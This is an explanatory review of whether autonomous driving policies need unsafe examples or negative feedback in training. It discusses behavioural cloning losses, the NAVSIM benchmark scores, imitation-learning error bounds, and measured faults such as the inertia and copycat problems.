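# Unsafe examples and negative feedback in training autonomous driving policies

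## How driving policies are trained and what counts as an unsafe example

A driving policy is the learned function in a self-driving car that turns what the car senses into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Its input is usually camera images, sometimes with laser range measurements (LiDAR), along with the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". Many current policies output a trajectory, the car's planned positions over the next few seconds, which a conventional controller then follows. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace learned driving policies back to ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped road images to steering commands, and to PilotNet, a later network that learned from human driving and controlled a car on real roads.

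Developers train most autonomous driving policies by imitation. They record competent drivers and adjust the policy until its output in each recorded situation matches what the driver did. These recordings contain very few crashes and don't identify the actions the driver was right to avoid. Researchers disagree about whether a policy also needs examples of unsafe driving or can learn from safe driving alone if there is enough of it.

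### Copying a careful driver

An expert demonstration is a recording of what a competent driver saw and did. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on many such demonstrations. The policy outputs an action for each recorded observation, and training reduces the difference between that action and the driver's.

Take a narrow street with a car parked on the right. The policy's car is moving at 5 metres per second, the parked car's rear bumper is 10 metres ahead, and getting past requires a shift of at least 1 metre to the left. In the recording the human shifts 1.5 metres, passes with half a metre to spare and covers 20 metres in four seconds. The demonstration holds this as eight positions, one every half second. A common way to measure the gap, which Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAlign-VLA*, use for the trajectory part of their training, is the mean squared error

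$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-\hat{a}_t\rVert^2$$

where $a_t$ is the human's position at step $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ the policy's, and $T$ the number of steps.

Suppose the policy gets four positions exactly right and is 60 centimetres too far to one side at the four beside the parked car. The loss is 4 × 0.36 / 8 = 0.18 square metres, whether the error is to the left or the right. An error to the left leaves 1.1 metres between the cars, which is harmless on an empty street, but an error to the right makes the car scrape along the parked one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the same problem applies to comfort, since two trajectories can be equally far from the human's even if one is smooth and the other is full of needless braking.

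A second weakness of squared error is that it averages different safe choices. If half the recorded drivers pass the parked car as described and the other half brake and stop after 5 metres to wait, both choices are safe, but the single answer that minimises squared error is the average of the two. After four seconds, that average is 12.5 metres along and 0.75 metres out, inside the parked car. Many newer policies produce a probability distribution over trajectories, or a sequence of discrete action tokens, and can represent "pass" and "wait" as separate choices. The fault therefore lies in the loss rather than the safe data, and a failure of behavioural cloning is not automatically a failure of training on safe driving.

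### Four kinds of unsafe example

People use "unsafe example" for at least four different things, and each has a different effect on training.

A recovery example pairs an unsafe state with an action that corrects it. For instance, a car has drifted towards the kerb and is heading for a parked car, and the demonstration shows the driver steering away in time. Because the action is good even though the state is dangerous, ordinary behavioural cloning can copy it without any change to the loss. Developers can also create such examples by perturbing recorded data.

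Training data can also contain unsafe actions that aren't labelled as unsafe. For example, a driver may squeeze past at speed with a hand's breadth to spare, and the clip goes into the dataset as an ordinary demonstration. Behavioural cloning then trains the policy to imitate that pass just as it would a careful one. Developers try to prevent this when they remove crashes, near misses and poor driving before training, which yields pre-filtered safe data.

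If the same squeeze past the parked car is marked as something to avoid, it becomes a negative example, and the loss needs an extra term that moves the policy away from it. Tian and colleagues define negative samples broadly, as behaviour that violates safety constraints, and include both real collisions and synthesised risky trajectories. Their procedure computes the time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if all road users keep their present motion, and marks a recorded trajectory as negative if that time falls below a threshold. They then search for a safer alternative in the same scene and train on the pair. The alternative is useful because a negative example alone rules out one path but doesn't show whether to swing wider, slow down or stop.

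Finally, a training set can attach graded scores to many possible actions in one scene, both good and bad. *FlowR2A* (2026) does this on a large scale. It clusters 700,000 recorded trajectories to obtain 8,192 four-second ones, simulates each of these in every training scene, and stores the scores. Most of them score low in any given scene. From such data, a policy can learn that waiting behind the parked car is worse than passing it smoothly but much better than hitting it.

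Negative feedback is any training signal that lowers the policy's preference for an action. It includes negative examples, low scores, and a human driver's takeover from the automated system. Recovery examples are not negative feedback, because they only demonstrate actions to take. If a policy improves after a developer adds crash-related footage, one has to determine which of these signals the footage supplied before counting the result for or against negative feedback.

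### What "full supervision" means

The phrase "full supervision" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Guan and colleagues list the supervision signals in current use, including copied human driving, privileged teachers (models that have access to the true state of the scene during training), labels for detected objects, questions and answers in language, and the preferences of human raters. A policy could have full supervision of one kind and none of another. A network with a label on every vehicle and lane marking may have been trained without any grades for bad manoeuvres.

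From here on, full supervision means training that grades both safe and unsafe actions in each scene, not only the action the human took. "Full" refers to the range of grades, from bad to good, and doesn't mean that every possible path is graded, since even 8,192 candidates are a finite sample.

### The two positions

There is a reasonable case for training on safe data alone. Recordings of careful driving carry information about what to avoid. If ten thousand drivers pass parked cars with at least half a metre to spare and none passes with five centimetres, a policy that outputs probabilities will assign very little to the five-centimetre pass, because probabilities sum to one and training has raised those of the wider passes. Careful drivers also drift a little and correct themselves, so a large enough collection contains mild recovery examples without any crashes. Labels for unsafe actions,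 meanwhile, can wrongly mark good driving as unsafe, and a policy trained on them learns to avoid it. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, tried to add a traffic-light rule to their scoring of recorded driving but dropped it after frequently finding false violations by the human driver, which they attributed to the processing of the traffic-light annotations.

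On the other side, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, argue that an expert trajectory shows a policy what to imitate but not which nearby alternatives are dangerous. They add that failures are scarce in real driving data, so a policy has little chance to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe driving by itself. Tian and colleagues argue much the same about collisions and near misses. Both groups make this claim to motivate their own methods, and at this stage it is a premise rather than a finding.

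The disagreement is mostly about the errors that remain after training. A policy that reproduced safe driving perfectly in every situation would not need grades on alternative actions. Real policies still make some errors, and they also encounter situations that the recordings do not cover (distribution shift). Safe data can shrink the 60-centimetre error beside the parked car, and grades can train the policy to treat an error of 60 centimetres to the right as far worse than one of 60 centimetres to the left. How much safe data a policy needs before such grades stop mattering is an empirical question.

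### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing gives the policy recorded situations and compares its outputs with the recording, so its actions don't affect what comes next. In closed-loop testing they do. If the car ends up 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, the next camera image is taken from there. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM for closed-loop testing, a simulator that rebuilds three-dimensional scenes from real camera images and updates the car and the surrounding traffic at each step from the policy's plan. The same terms apply to training, where behavioural cloning on a fixed set of recordings is the standard open-loop method.

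Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can mislead badly. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving, and that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art distance errors on the dataset. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between average distance from the human's path and performance in closed-loop simulation.

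### NAVSIM and its scores

The NAVSIM benchmark is a compromise between the two kinds of test, and many of the results in this field come from it. It uses OpenScene, a reduced version of the nuPlan dataset with about 120 hours of real driving. The policy receives one moment from the recordings and produces a four-second plan. A simulated controller drives that plan in steps of a tenth of a second while the other road users repeat their recorded motion, and a set of rules then scores the result. The test is open-loop in the sense above, with a simulated outcome, because the policy never observes the scene again after planning, although *FlowR2A* describes it as closed-loop simulation.

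The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Papers usually multiply it by 100. Dauner and colleagues define the parts as follows.

| Part | What the rule checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision | 1 if not; 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone; 0 for one with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist |
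| DAC, drivable area compliance | Whether every corner of the car stays on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 1 or 0 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner achieves safely | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision | 1 or 0 |
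| C, comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within fixed limits | 1 or 0 |

Under the rules, the car is at fault in a collision if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or hits something with its side while in an intersection or straddling several lanes. It is generally not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind.

On the street with the parked car, suppose the reference planner covers 25 metres. The human's pass covers 20, so EP is 0.8, and if nothing else loses points the score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7. Stopping after 5 metres to wait gives an EP of 0.2 and a score of 66.7. A driver who heads straight for the bumper and swerves only when it is 4 metres away, 0.8 seconds at that speed, gets a TTC of 0 and a score of 50. If the car makes the same progress but scrapes the parked vehicle, the fraction is still 6/12, but NC is 0, so the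 whole score is 0 × 1 × 0.5 = 0, regardless of progress or comfort.

The scale is coarser than these four numbers make it look. A smooth, parallel pass with one centimetre to spare can score the same as one with half a metre, because the rules don't measure sideways clearance. In the first version, the comfort score also barely distinguished between policies. A baseline that holds its speed and heading scores 100 on comfort, and *FlowR2A* notes a known issue in the calculation that gives almost every candidate full marks. *NAVSIM* reports near-perfect comfort for its imitation-trained policies and takes this as a sign that smooth driving comes naturally from copying humans, but the result probably shouldn't count as even a small point in favour of safe data.

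The standard test set for this score is navtest, and *SV-WAM* (2026) gives its official size as 12,146 scenarios. Humans score 94.8 on it, and the constant-speed baseline scores 20.6. TransFuser, a policy that learns by imitation, scores 84.0, and three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 83.3 and 84.4. A half-point gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a better policy.

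The matching training set, navtrain, has about 103,000 samples and is already filtered for safety. Dauner and colleagues removed every moment in which the human scored below 80, along with moments so easy that the constant-speed baseline scored above 80. A TTC failure caps the score at 58.3, so the filter removes every human near miss that the rule detects. The human driver's TTC score is 97.9 in the unfiltered recordings and 100 in navtrain. Dauner and colleagues point out that many of the removed moments were annotation errors, not bad driving, but a policy that only imitates navtrain still sees no demonstration that fails the collision, road-area or TTC rules.

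NAVSIM's second version replaces PDMS with the Extended PDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

DDC penalises driving against the traffic, TLC penalises running a red light, and LK checks lane keeping. HC repeats the comfort test with the car's recorded motion placed in front of the plan, which exposes a jolt at the join, and EC checks that consecutive plans agree. A filter gives the policy full marks on any part where the human driver scores zero. The parked car shows why this is needed. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set LK to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, as it does when a driver passes the parked car at 5 metres per second. Without the filter, the correct manoeuvre would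 lose 12.5 points. However, the filter also removes the penalty when the human driver makes a real mistake, a risk that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

The harder test set, navhard, has 450 real scenes, chosen partly by hand and partly by looking for cases where leading planners failed. It adds 5,462 synthetic views, rendered in advance from positions around the point the human reached four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. The policy plans first from the real scene and then from the synthetic views, and the views nearest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages, so 80 followed by 60 gives 48. This captures some of what a closed-loop test measures, because the policy has to continue from places the human never was. Latent TransFuser, a camera-only relative of TransFuser, scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images, 61.0 on synthetic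 copies of them and 44.2 on the displaced views, so most of the drop came from the displacement rather than the rendering.

Cao and colleagues found that the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation between planners in closed-loop simulation, against 70% for a single stage. They do not claim a similar link to performance on real roads. They also advise against reporting EPDMS on navtest without the second stage, a practice that is still common. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 93.3 on navtest and 40.4 on navhard for the same policy.

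## What theory says about learning from safe driving alone

Recordings of safe driving may not be enough, for two theoretical reasons. The first is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the car into a situation that no careful driver recorded, and the policy makes further mistakes there. The second is that an imitation loss does not rank the actions the human didn't take. These problems call for different data, though people often conflate them. Compounding error is a reason to show the policy unsafe states along with the right way out of them, but only the missing ranking is a reason to show it unsafe actions.

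### How small mistakes compound

Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that imitation breaks this assumption because the policy's actions determine its later inputs. The resulting mismatch is called distribution shift. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in driving, where a policy that learns passively from recordings does not learn how its own actions change what happens next.

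Suppose a policy makes T = 100 decisions, ten per second for ten seconds. In situations that the human drivers recorded, it picks a different action from theirs with probability e = 0.001. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as a step can be. The extra cost, compared with the human's driving, then has a simple upper limit:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the human would have been, so the error rate of 0.001 applies.
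2. The chance of at least one mistake in the run is therefore at most eT = 0.1.
3. After a mistake, the car may be in a situation outside the recordings. The error rate of 0.001 guarantees nothing there, and every remaining step, up to 100 of them, may cost 1.
4. The expected extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is eT².

The total reaches 10 only if the mistakes happen at the very start. If they are equally likely at every step, the total is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05, which is still of order eT². Either way, doubling the length of the drive can make the total about four times as large.

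*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states this bound and cites problems that reach it, up to a constant. In one, from Kääriäinen (2006), a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous item. It is given the correct previous item in training, but its own last prediction in use. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

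Now suppose an expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, and the policy learns to match those labels with an error rate e of 0.001. If the expert takes over after step 40 in one run and after step 41 in another, the runs differ only in who chose the action at step 41, so their results differ only if the policy chose wrongly there. Let u be the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add when the expert drives from then on. Moving the handover from step 40 to step 41 then adds at most 0.001 × u bad steps on average, and summing over all T = 100 steps gives at most uTe. If a wrong action adds one bad step, the total is at most 0.1. If the expert needs five bad steps to recover, the total is at most 0.5, still far below 10.

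The improvement depends on u. Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T, in which case the bound is no better than before. A driver can correct a 20-centimetre drift in a second or two, so u is small. But if the wrong action drives the car under a lorry, the expert can't undo it, and u is large. The two error rates are also measured on different situations, and 0.001 may be harder to reach in the messier ones that the policy's own driving produces than on clean recordings.

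This kind of training, whose best-known version is Ross and colleagues' DAgger procedure, uses only correct actions as labels. The expert shows that the car should steer left from a given position, but nobody marks steering right as wrong. The policy gets examples of recovery, which are all that the theory of compounding error requires.

### Is the quadratic growth avoidable?

For years this was the standard theoretical case against plain behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent disadvantage came from the way theorists had analysed it. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss

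$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid x_t^i)}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, $x_t^i$ the situation at step t of demonstration i, $a_t^i$ the expert's action there, and $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives to that action. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

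R is the largest total reward a drive can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, a stand-in for the model's complexity. T does not appear in the formula. If a drive earns 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the length of the drive makes no difference. If every step earns up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, rather than with T² as in the older analysis.

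The proof counts whole drives in which the policy and the expert disagree at least once, while the older proof counted wrong steps. Their drives are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is driving. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate that chance.

This doesn't contradict the earlier arithmetic, since a policy stuck at e = 0.001 can still accumulate a total loss of 10. The new result describes how fast errors shrink as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. In the older analysis, the error per step falls in proportion to 1/n, while in the newer one, the chance of any disagreement over an entire drive falls at that rate. Foster and colleagues also proved that correcting the policy in states it reaches itself cannot improve on their bound in general without further assumptions about the policies.

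Their result has four assumptions:

- The network must be able to represent the expert's policy.
- The policies must share parameters across time steps, as most networks do. Otherwise |Π| grows with T and the old penalty returns.
- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.
- The total reward must have a fixed upper limit.

Human drivers clearly violate the third of these conditions. For an expert whose behavior varies, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and the T² factor can return. How much worse the bound gets depends on how much the expert's variation affects the outcome. If passing a parked car and waiting behind it are about equally good, a mix of the two among drivers worsens the bound only slightly.

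The first assumption is more troublesome. A driver may slow down because of a siren or a pedestrian's glance that the car's sensors miss, and no network can reproduce that choice from its inputs. Foster and colleagues show that the factor of T can reappear if even the best available policy has some error per step, although it does not under a stricter measure of fit over whole drives. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites later work by Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) in which error amplification also reappears when the network cannot represent the expert.

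Noise in the expert's feedback is even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from recordings of a noisy expert can make errors that grow exponentially with T. Its upper bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(T+2), where η is the noise level. At T = 100, this factor is about 2.8 for η = 0.01 and about 187 for η = 0.05.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks including a simple simulated car that moves forward one cell at a time on a grid and can stay in its lane or shift left or right to avoid obstacles. Performance got slightly worse on longer courses, which they attributed to the need for a more complex policy. The result mildly supports cloning, but the car has only three actions and the simulation doesn't model physics.

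They also describe a case where online correction works much better than learning from recordings alone. In a two-step problem, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that practises the repair needs only a few episodes, while one restricted to recordings has to learn the difficult first action. Merging into traffic may be a bit like this, because reproducing the moment a human chooses to move over is difficult, and restoring a safe gap afterwards is much easier.

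### Continuous steering and speed

All of the bounds so far assume that the policy matches the expert exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for three lane choices but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a smooth function. The learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n and may still have zero chance of producing exactly the right value. If any difference counts as a mistake, e is 1 at every step and the bounds are uninformative.

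With continuous actions, it matters whether the system shrinks or enlarges small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, and they found that stability does not guarantee safety. In some problems, the system is stable with and without the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic, but the cost still grows at least as fast as 1.05^T times the training error, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, that factor is about 131. The result covers every learner whose policy is smooth and has no memory, as long as any randomness in its actions is the same in all situations.

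If the system can be unstable without control, the lower bound grows as 2^T over T steps, again up to a ceiling, so ten steps can increase it by a factor of 1,024. The bound applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings.

A one-dimensional example shows why recordings of safe driving may not teach a learner to correct errors. Let x be the car's distance from the correct line. At each step, x is multiplied by either +1.1 or −1.1, and the steering correction is then added. The learner doesn't know which sign is right, and the recordings don't reveal it because the expert stays on the line, where x is 0. If the sign is plus, a correction of −1.1x removes the error completely. If it is minus, the same correction turns an error of 1 centimetre into 2.2 centimetres on the other side, then 4.84, and the error keeps growing. No fixed multiple of x keeps the car near the line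 under both signs.

Simchowitz and colleagues also note that this problem can be avoided when the dynamics are known, by restricting the learner to policies that keep the system stable. Engineers know which way a car moves when the wheels turn, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary lane keeping. They are more worrying for driving in traffic, where the dynamics include other drivers' reactions, which nobody knows precisely.

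The lower bounds also hold for learners that know how bad every outcome is, including offline reinforcement learning, which trains on fixed recordings with rewards attached. Negative feedback therefore does not always prevent compounding error. If the data never leave the expert's path, labelling the kerb as bad does not teach the learner how to get back from it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert can steady the system. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) apply this idea by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data contain small deviations and the expert's response to them. Their theory requires no repeated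 rounds of expert labelling, and on a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that use such rounds. The added data again pair disturbed states with good actions.

The same group found a second remedy for systems that are stable without feedback. The policy predicts several actions at once and executes them all before taking a new observation, which keeps errors from compounding. Policies that plan a trajectory should get some of this benefit, since a good tracking controller makes the link between planned and actual position stable. The benefit is only partial because a car can't drive for four seconds without new observations. The planner that Zhang, Guo and colleagues built, for example, executes only the first part of each trajectory before planning again.

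Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed robots whose controllers respond to the position error and its rate of change. In a simple version of the model, stiffer settings increase the variation in position and more damping reduces it, so two robots with the same imitation loss can fail at different rates if their controllers are set differently. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly found, in a simulation of their hard but stable system, that the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the policy performed worse when run.

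### What a copying loss leaves unranked

Even a policy that never drifts can make one bad choice. To separate this from compounding error, it helps to write the extra cost exactly, as Ross and colleagues do in their proof:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_t,a_t^*)\big]$$

J is the expected total cost of a drive by the policy π or the expert π\*. At step t, the policy reaches situation $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, where the expert would take $a_t^*$. Q is the cost from that step onwards if the expert takes over straight after the action. Copying the expert makes the two actions agree more often, so more terms are zero, but it doesn't directly control how large a term is when they disagree.

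Squared error against a human's path ignores the position of the car ahead, so it can give a safe plan and a collision the same loss. Suppose a driver brakes behind a queue and stops 80 centimetres from the car ahead. One plan stops 1 metre short of the human's stopping point and another 1 metre beyond it. The squared error at the stopping point is 1 square metre for both, and if their errors along the way are also equal and opposite, their total losses are equal. The short plan leaves a gap of 1.8 metres. The long plan ends 20 centimetres past the other car's bumper, and at a steady deceleration of 3 metres per second squared it hits that car at about 1.1 metres per second. If the human had left a gap of 2 metres, the long plan would have been harmless, with the same loss.

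*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of emergency braking to make this argument for its method, which trains a policy to prefer safe trajectories over unsafe ones.

Whether overshooting or stopping short is worse depends on the scene. Overshooting is worse in the queue, but just past a level crossing, stopping a metre short may leave the back of the car on the rails. A fixed correction to the loss, such as penalising overshooting more, will therefore get some scenes wrong.

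The logarithmic loss can also be the same for a safe policy and an unsafe one. Suppose two policies each give the human's stop a probability of 90%, but one puts the remaining 10% on the short stop and the other puts it on the long stop. Both have a loss of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, on this recording, but one of them crashes in a tenth of such stops.

Over thousands of queues, the second policy will have the higher loss, because careful drivers sometimes stop a little short but almost never hit the car ahead. However, the loss ranks actions only by how common they are. Careful drivers may stop 6 metres short about as rarely as they hit the car ahead. If so, training on their recordings does little to make the policy treat the collision as worse, even though stopping short is mostly harmless.

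Graded unsafe actions supply this missing information. They don't have to come from real crashes, since a simulator can check whether a planned path overlaps another car. However, penalties for rare events make a noisy training signal. With grades, training can move the 10% from the long stop to the short one even if the total error stays the same.

However, theory only partly supports the use of grades. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the learner receives the value of every possible action, not just the one the expert chose. The learner needed only a few episodes, however complicated the expert was, if it received these values in situations it had reached itself. Adding the same information to the expert's recordings gave no such advantage. Foster and colleagues describe their constructions as somewhat contrived, and the problem does not resemble driving. Still,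 the result is a reason not to assume that grades on recorded scenes must help, and it suggests that unsafe actions may be most informative in the states a policy reaches itself.

### When safe data would be enough

In theory, safe driving data alone are enough if the policy copies the driver almost exactly, the recordings cover every situation the policy will reach, and the system damps the remaining errors. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. In a stable system, for example, a small copying error causes only a small position error, so the copy doesn't need to be perfect.

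How small a policy's error must be to avoid collisions depends on the margins in the data. The guarantees that Simchowitz and colleagues give for stable systems assume that cost changes gradually with position, but the cost of a collision jumps from zero at a gap of 1 centimetre to its full value at contact. If a driver always leaves half a metre around a stationary car, a policy that stays within 30 centimetres of the driver's path will not touch the car, even without having been trained on collisions. If the driver leaves 20 centimetres, the same policy may scrape it. Selecting drivers who keep generous margins therefore partly replaces negative examples.

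On real roads, a policy can plausibly copy the driver almost exactly in routine traffic, but this is much less plausible where the driver acts on something the sensors miss. Stability also holds only in some situations. A car with a good tracking controller will return to its lane after a small disturbance. But arriving half a second late at a junction can change whether another driver yields, after which events diverge from what would have happened had the car been on time, and a car cannot return to its original course after a collision.

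Coverage is the condition that fails most clearly. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, a policy with low imitation error can still fail in closed loop if the demonstrations don't cover the states it encounters. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note that rare situations take extremely long to capture on real roads, and that it would be unethical to deliberately put a self-driving car into dangerous ones to train it. A larger fleet will eventually record more of the rare situations that other road users cause, but it helps far less with those caused by a faulty policy's own mistakes, because careful drivers seldom get into them.

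## Faults measured in policies trained only on safe driving

Some policies trained only on safe driving stop and never start again, and some continue their previous action when they should change it. Both faults are well documented and come mainly from misleading correlations in the safe recordings. Researchers have reduced them without showing the policy any unsafe actions. Collisions in heavy traffic are harder to explain, and a lack of unsafe examples may contribute to them.

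### Stopping and not starting again

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their expert was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, obeyed the traffic rules and never crashed. They recorded more than 400 hours of its driving in one town, filtered this to 100 hours, and trained on 10 hours by default. The policy's inputs were a camera image, the car's speed and a route command.

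The recordings included some recovery examples. For 20% of the time, Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the steering so that the car drifted for half a second to two seconds. They trained the policy on the expert's corrections but not on the drift, so the training data contained no unsafe actions.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" tested driving policies on 25 routes, each with empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. A run failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. In the town and weather used for training, the best policy completed 97% of runs on empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90%, 56% and 24%.

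In some of the failed runs, the car did not collide with anything but stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved off. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. To see how this arises, suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the policy makes ten decisions per second. The recording then contains 300 decisions by a stationary driver, and only the last is to accelerate. A policy that stays put whenever its speed is zero matches 299 of those decisions without using the colour of the light, but it never moves off after stopping when it drives the car itself.

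More data from the same town didn't reliably help. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of data.

| Test | Hours of data | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, empty | 10 | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| | 100 | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather, empty | 10 | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| | 100 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
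| New town and weather, empty | 10 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| | 100 | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 10 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| | 100 | 43% | 29% | 28% |

In the new town and weather, the policy with more data collided less often but completed far fewer routes, because it ran out of time. These figures average three benchmark runs, not several training runs, so chance in training may explain part of the increase in timeouts. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell slightly. However, Codevilla and colleagues also compared data sizes using four training runs for each size, with networks that lacked the usual pre-training on photographs, and the inertia problem again grew with more data.

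This fault comes from the link between zero speed and no acceleration, which more recordings of the same kind only reinforce. Missing crash footage doesn't explain it, since a recording of a collision would not teach a stationary car to move off at a green light. Codevilla and colleagues found a partial remedy that also used no unsafe examples. They trained the image network to estimate the car's speed from the picture, which pushed it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. A penalty for lack of progress might also help, and it would be negative feedback without any unsafe example.

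The cause of the collisions in dense traffic is less clear. The policy had many demonstrations of the right action, braking behind other cars. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that it reacted better to the more common vehicle models and colours, which suggests that the training town had too little visual variety. But they didn't train a comparison policy on data with unsafe actions labelled as unsafe, so the experiment can't show how many of these collisions such labels would have prevented.

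Differences between training runs give a better reason to want such grades. Codevilla and colleagues found that the success rate in dense traffic could vary by up to 42% across twelve runs that differed only in their random seed. Pre-training on photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. When they looked closely at two networks with the same data and settings, they found that one was prone to rear-end collisions and the other often stopped when there was no danger.

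Grading unsafe actions could make training favor the second network, which a copying loss does not do. Training several networks on safe data and keeping the one that drives best in simulation would take fewer resources. This still uses collisions as feedback, but only to choose among finished policies.

### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is almost always on when the driver is braking, so a network can get a low training error by braking when the light is on. When that policy drives, it doesn't brake even for a pedestrian in the road,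 because it brakes only if the light is already on, and the light stays off until the policy brakes.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the actual hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The light and the braking occur together in every recording, so more recordings of the same kind do not separate them.

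De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simple control tasks and video games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one version's input also showed the expert's previous action. In the game Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse. Since the demonstrations were otherwise the same, a lack of failures in the data can't explain the difference.

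Their evidence from driving is weaker. It comes from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, in which Wang and colleagues compared policies with and without the car's past path as an input. The policy with the past path fitted held-out recordings better, but it covered a distance of 145, versus 269 without it, and averaged 6.5 (±5.7) collisions, versus 3.4 (±2.6). The margins on the collision figures are wide, and a larger input can hurt a network for other reasons, such as overfitting.

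The copycat problem is the form of causal confusion that matters most in driving. As *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) notes, an expert's successive actions are so similar that a standard imitation policy learns to repeat the last one. The policy can do this even without seeing that action, because it can infer it from the car's speed or recent path. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a training recipe from a research group that publishes open driving policies, describes the danger that a policy that has learned to hold its speed will brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

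Keeping the same speed when the car ahead brakes is a safety problem, unlike staying stopped at a green light, so unsafe examples could plausibly help. If the training data labeled keeping the same speed as a collision whenever the car ahead was braking, training would penalize this shortcut directly. Safe data can also be enough if the shortcut is harder to use. To make it harder, Waymo randomly hid the car's past motion while training ChauffeurNet, a policy that also failed under pure imitation.

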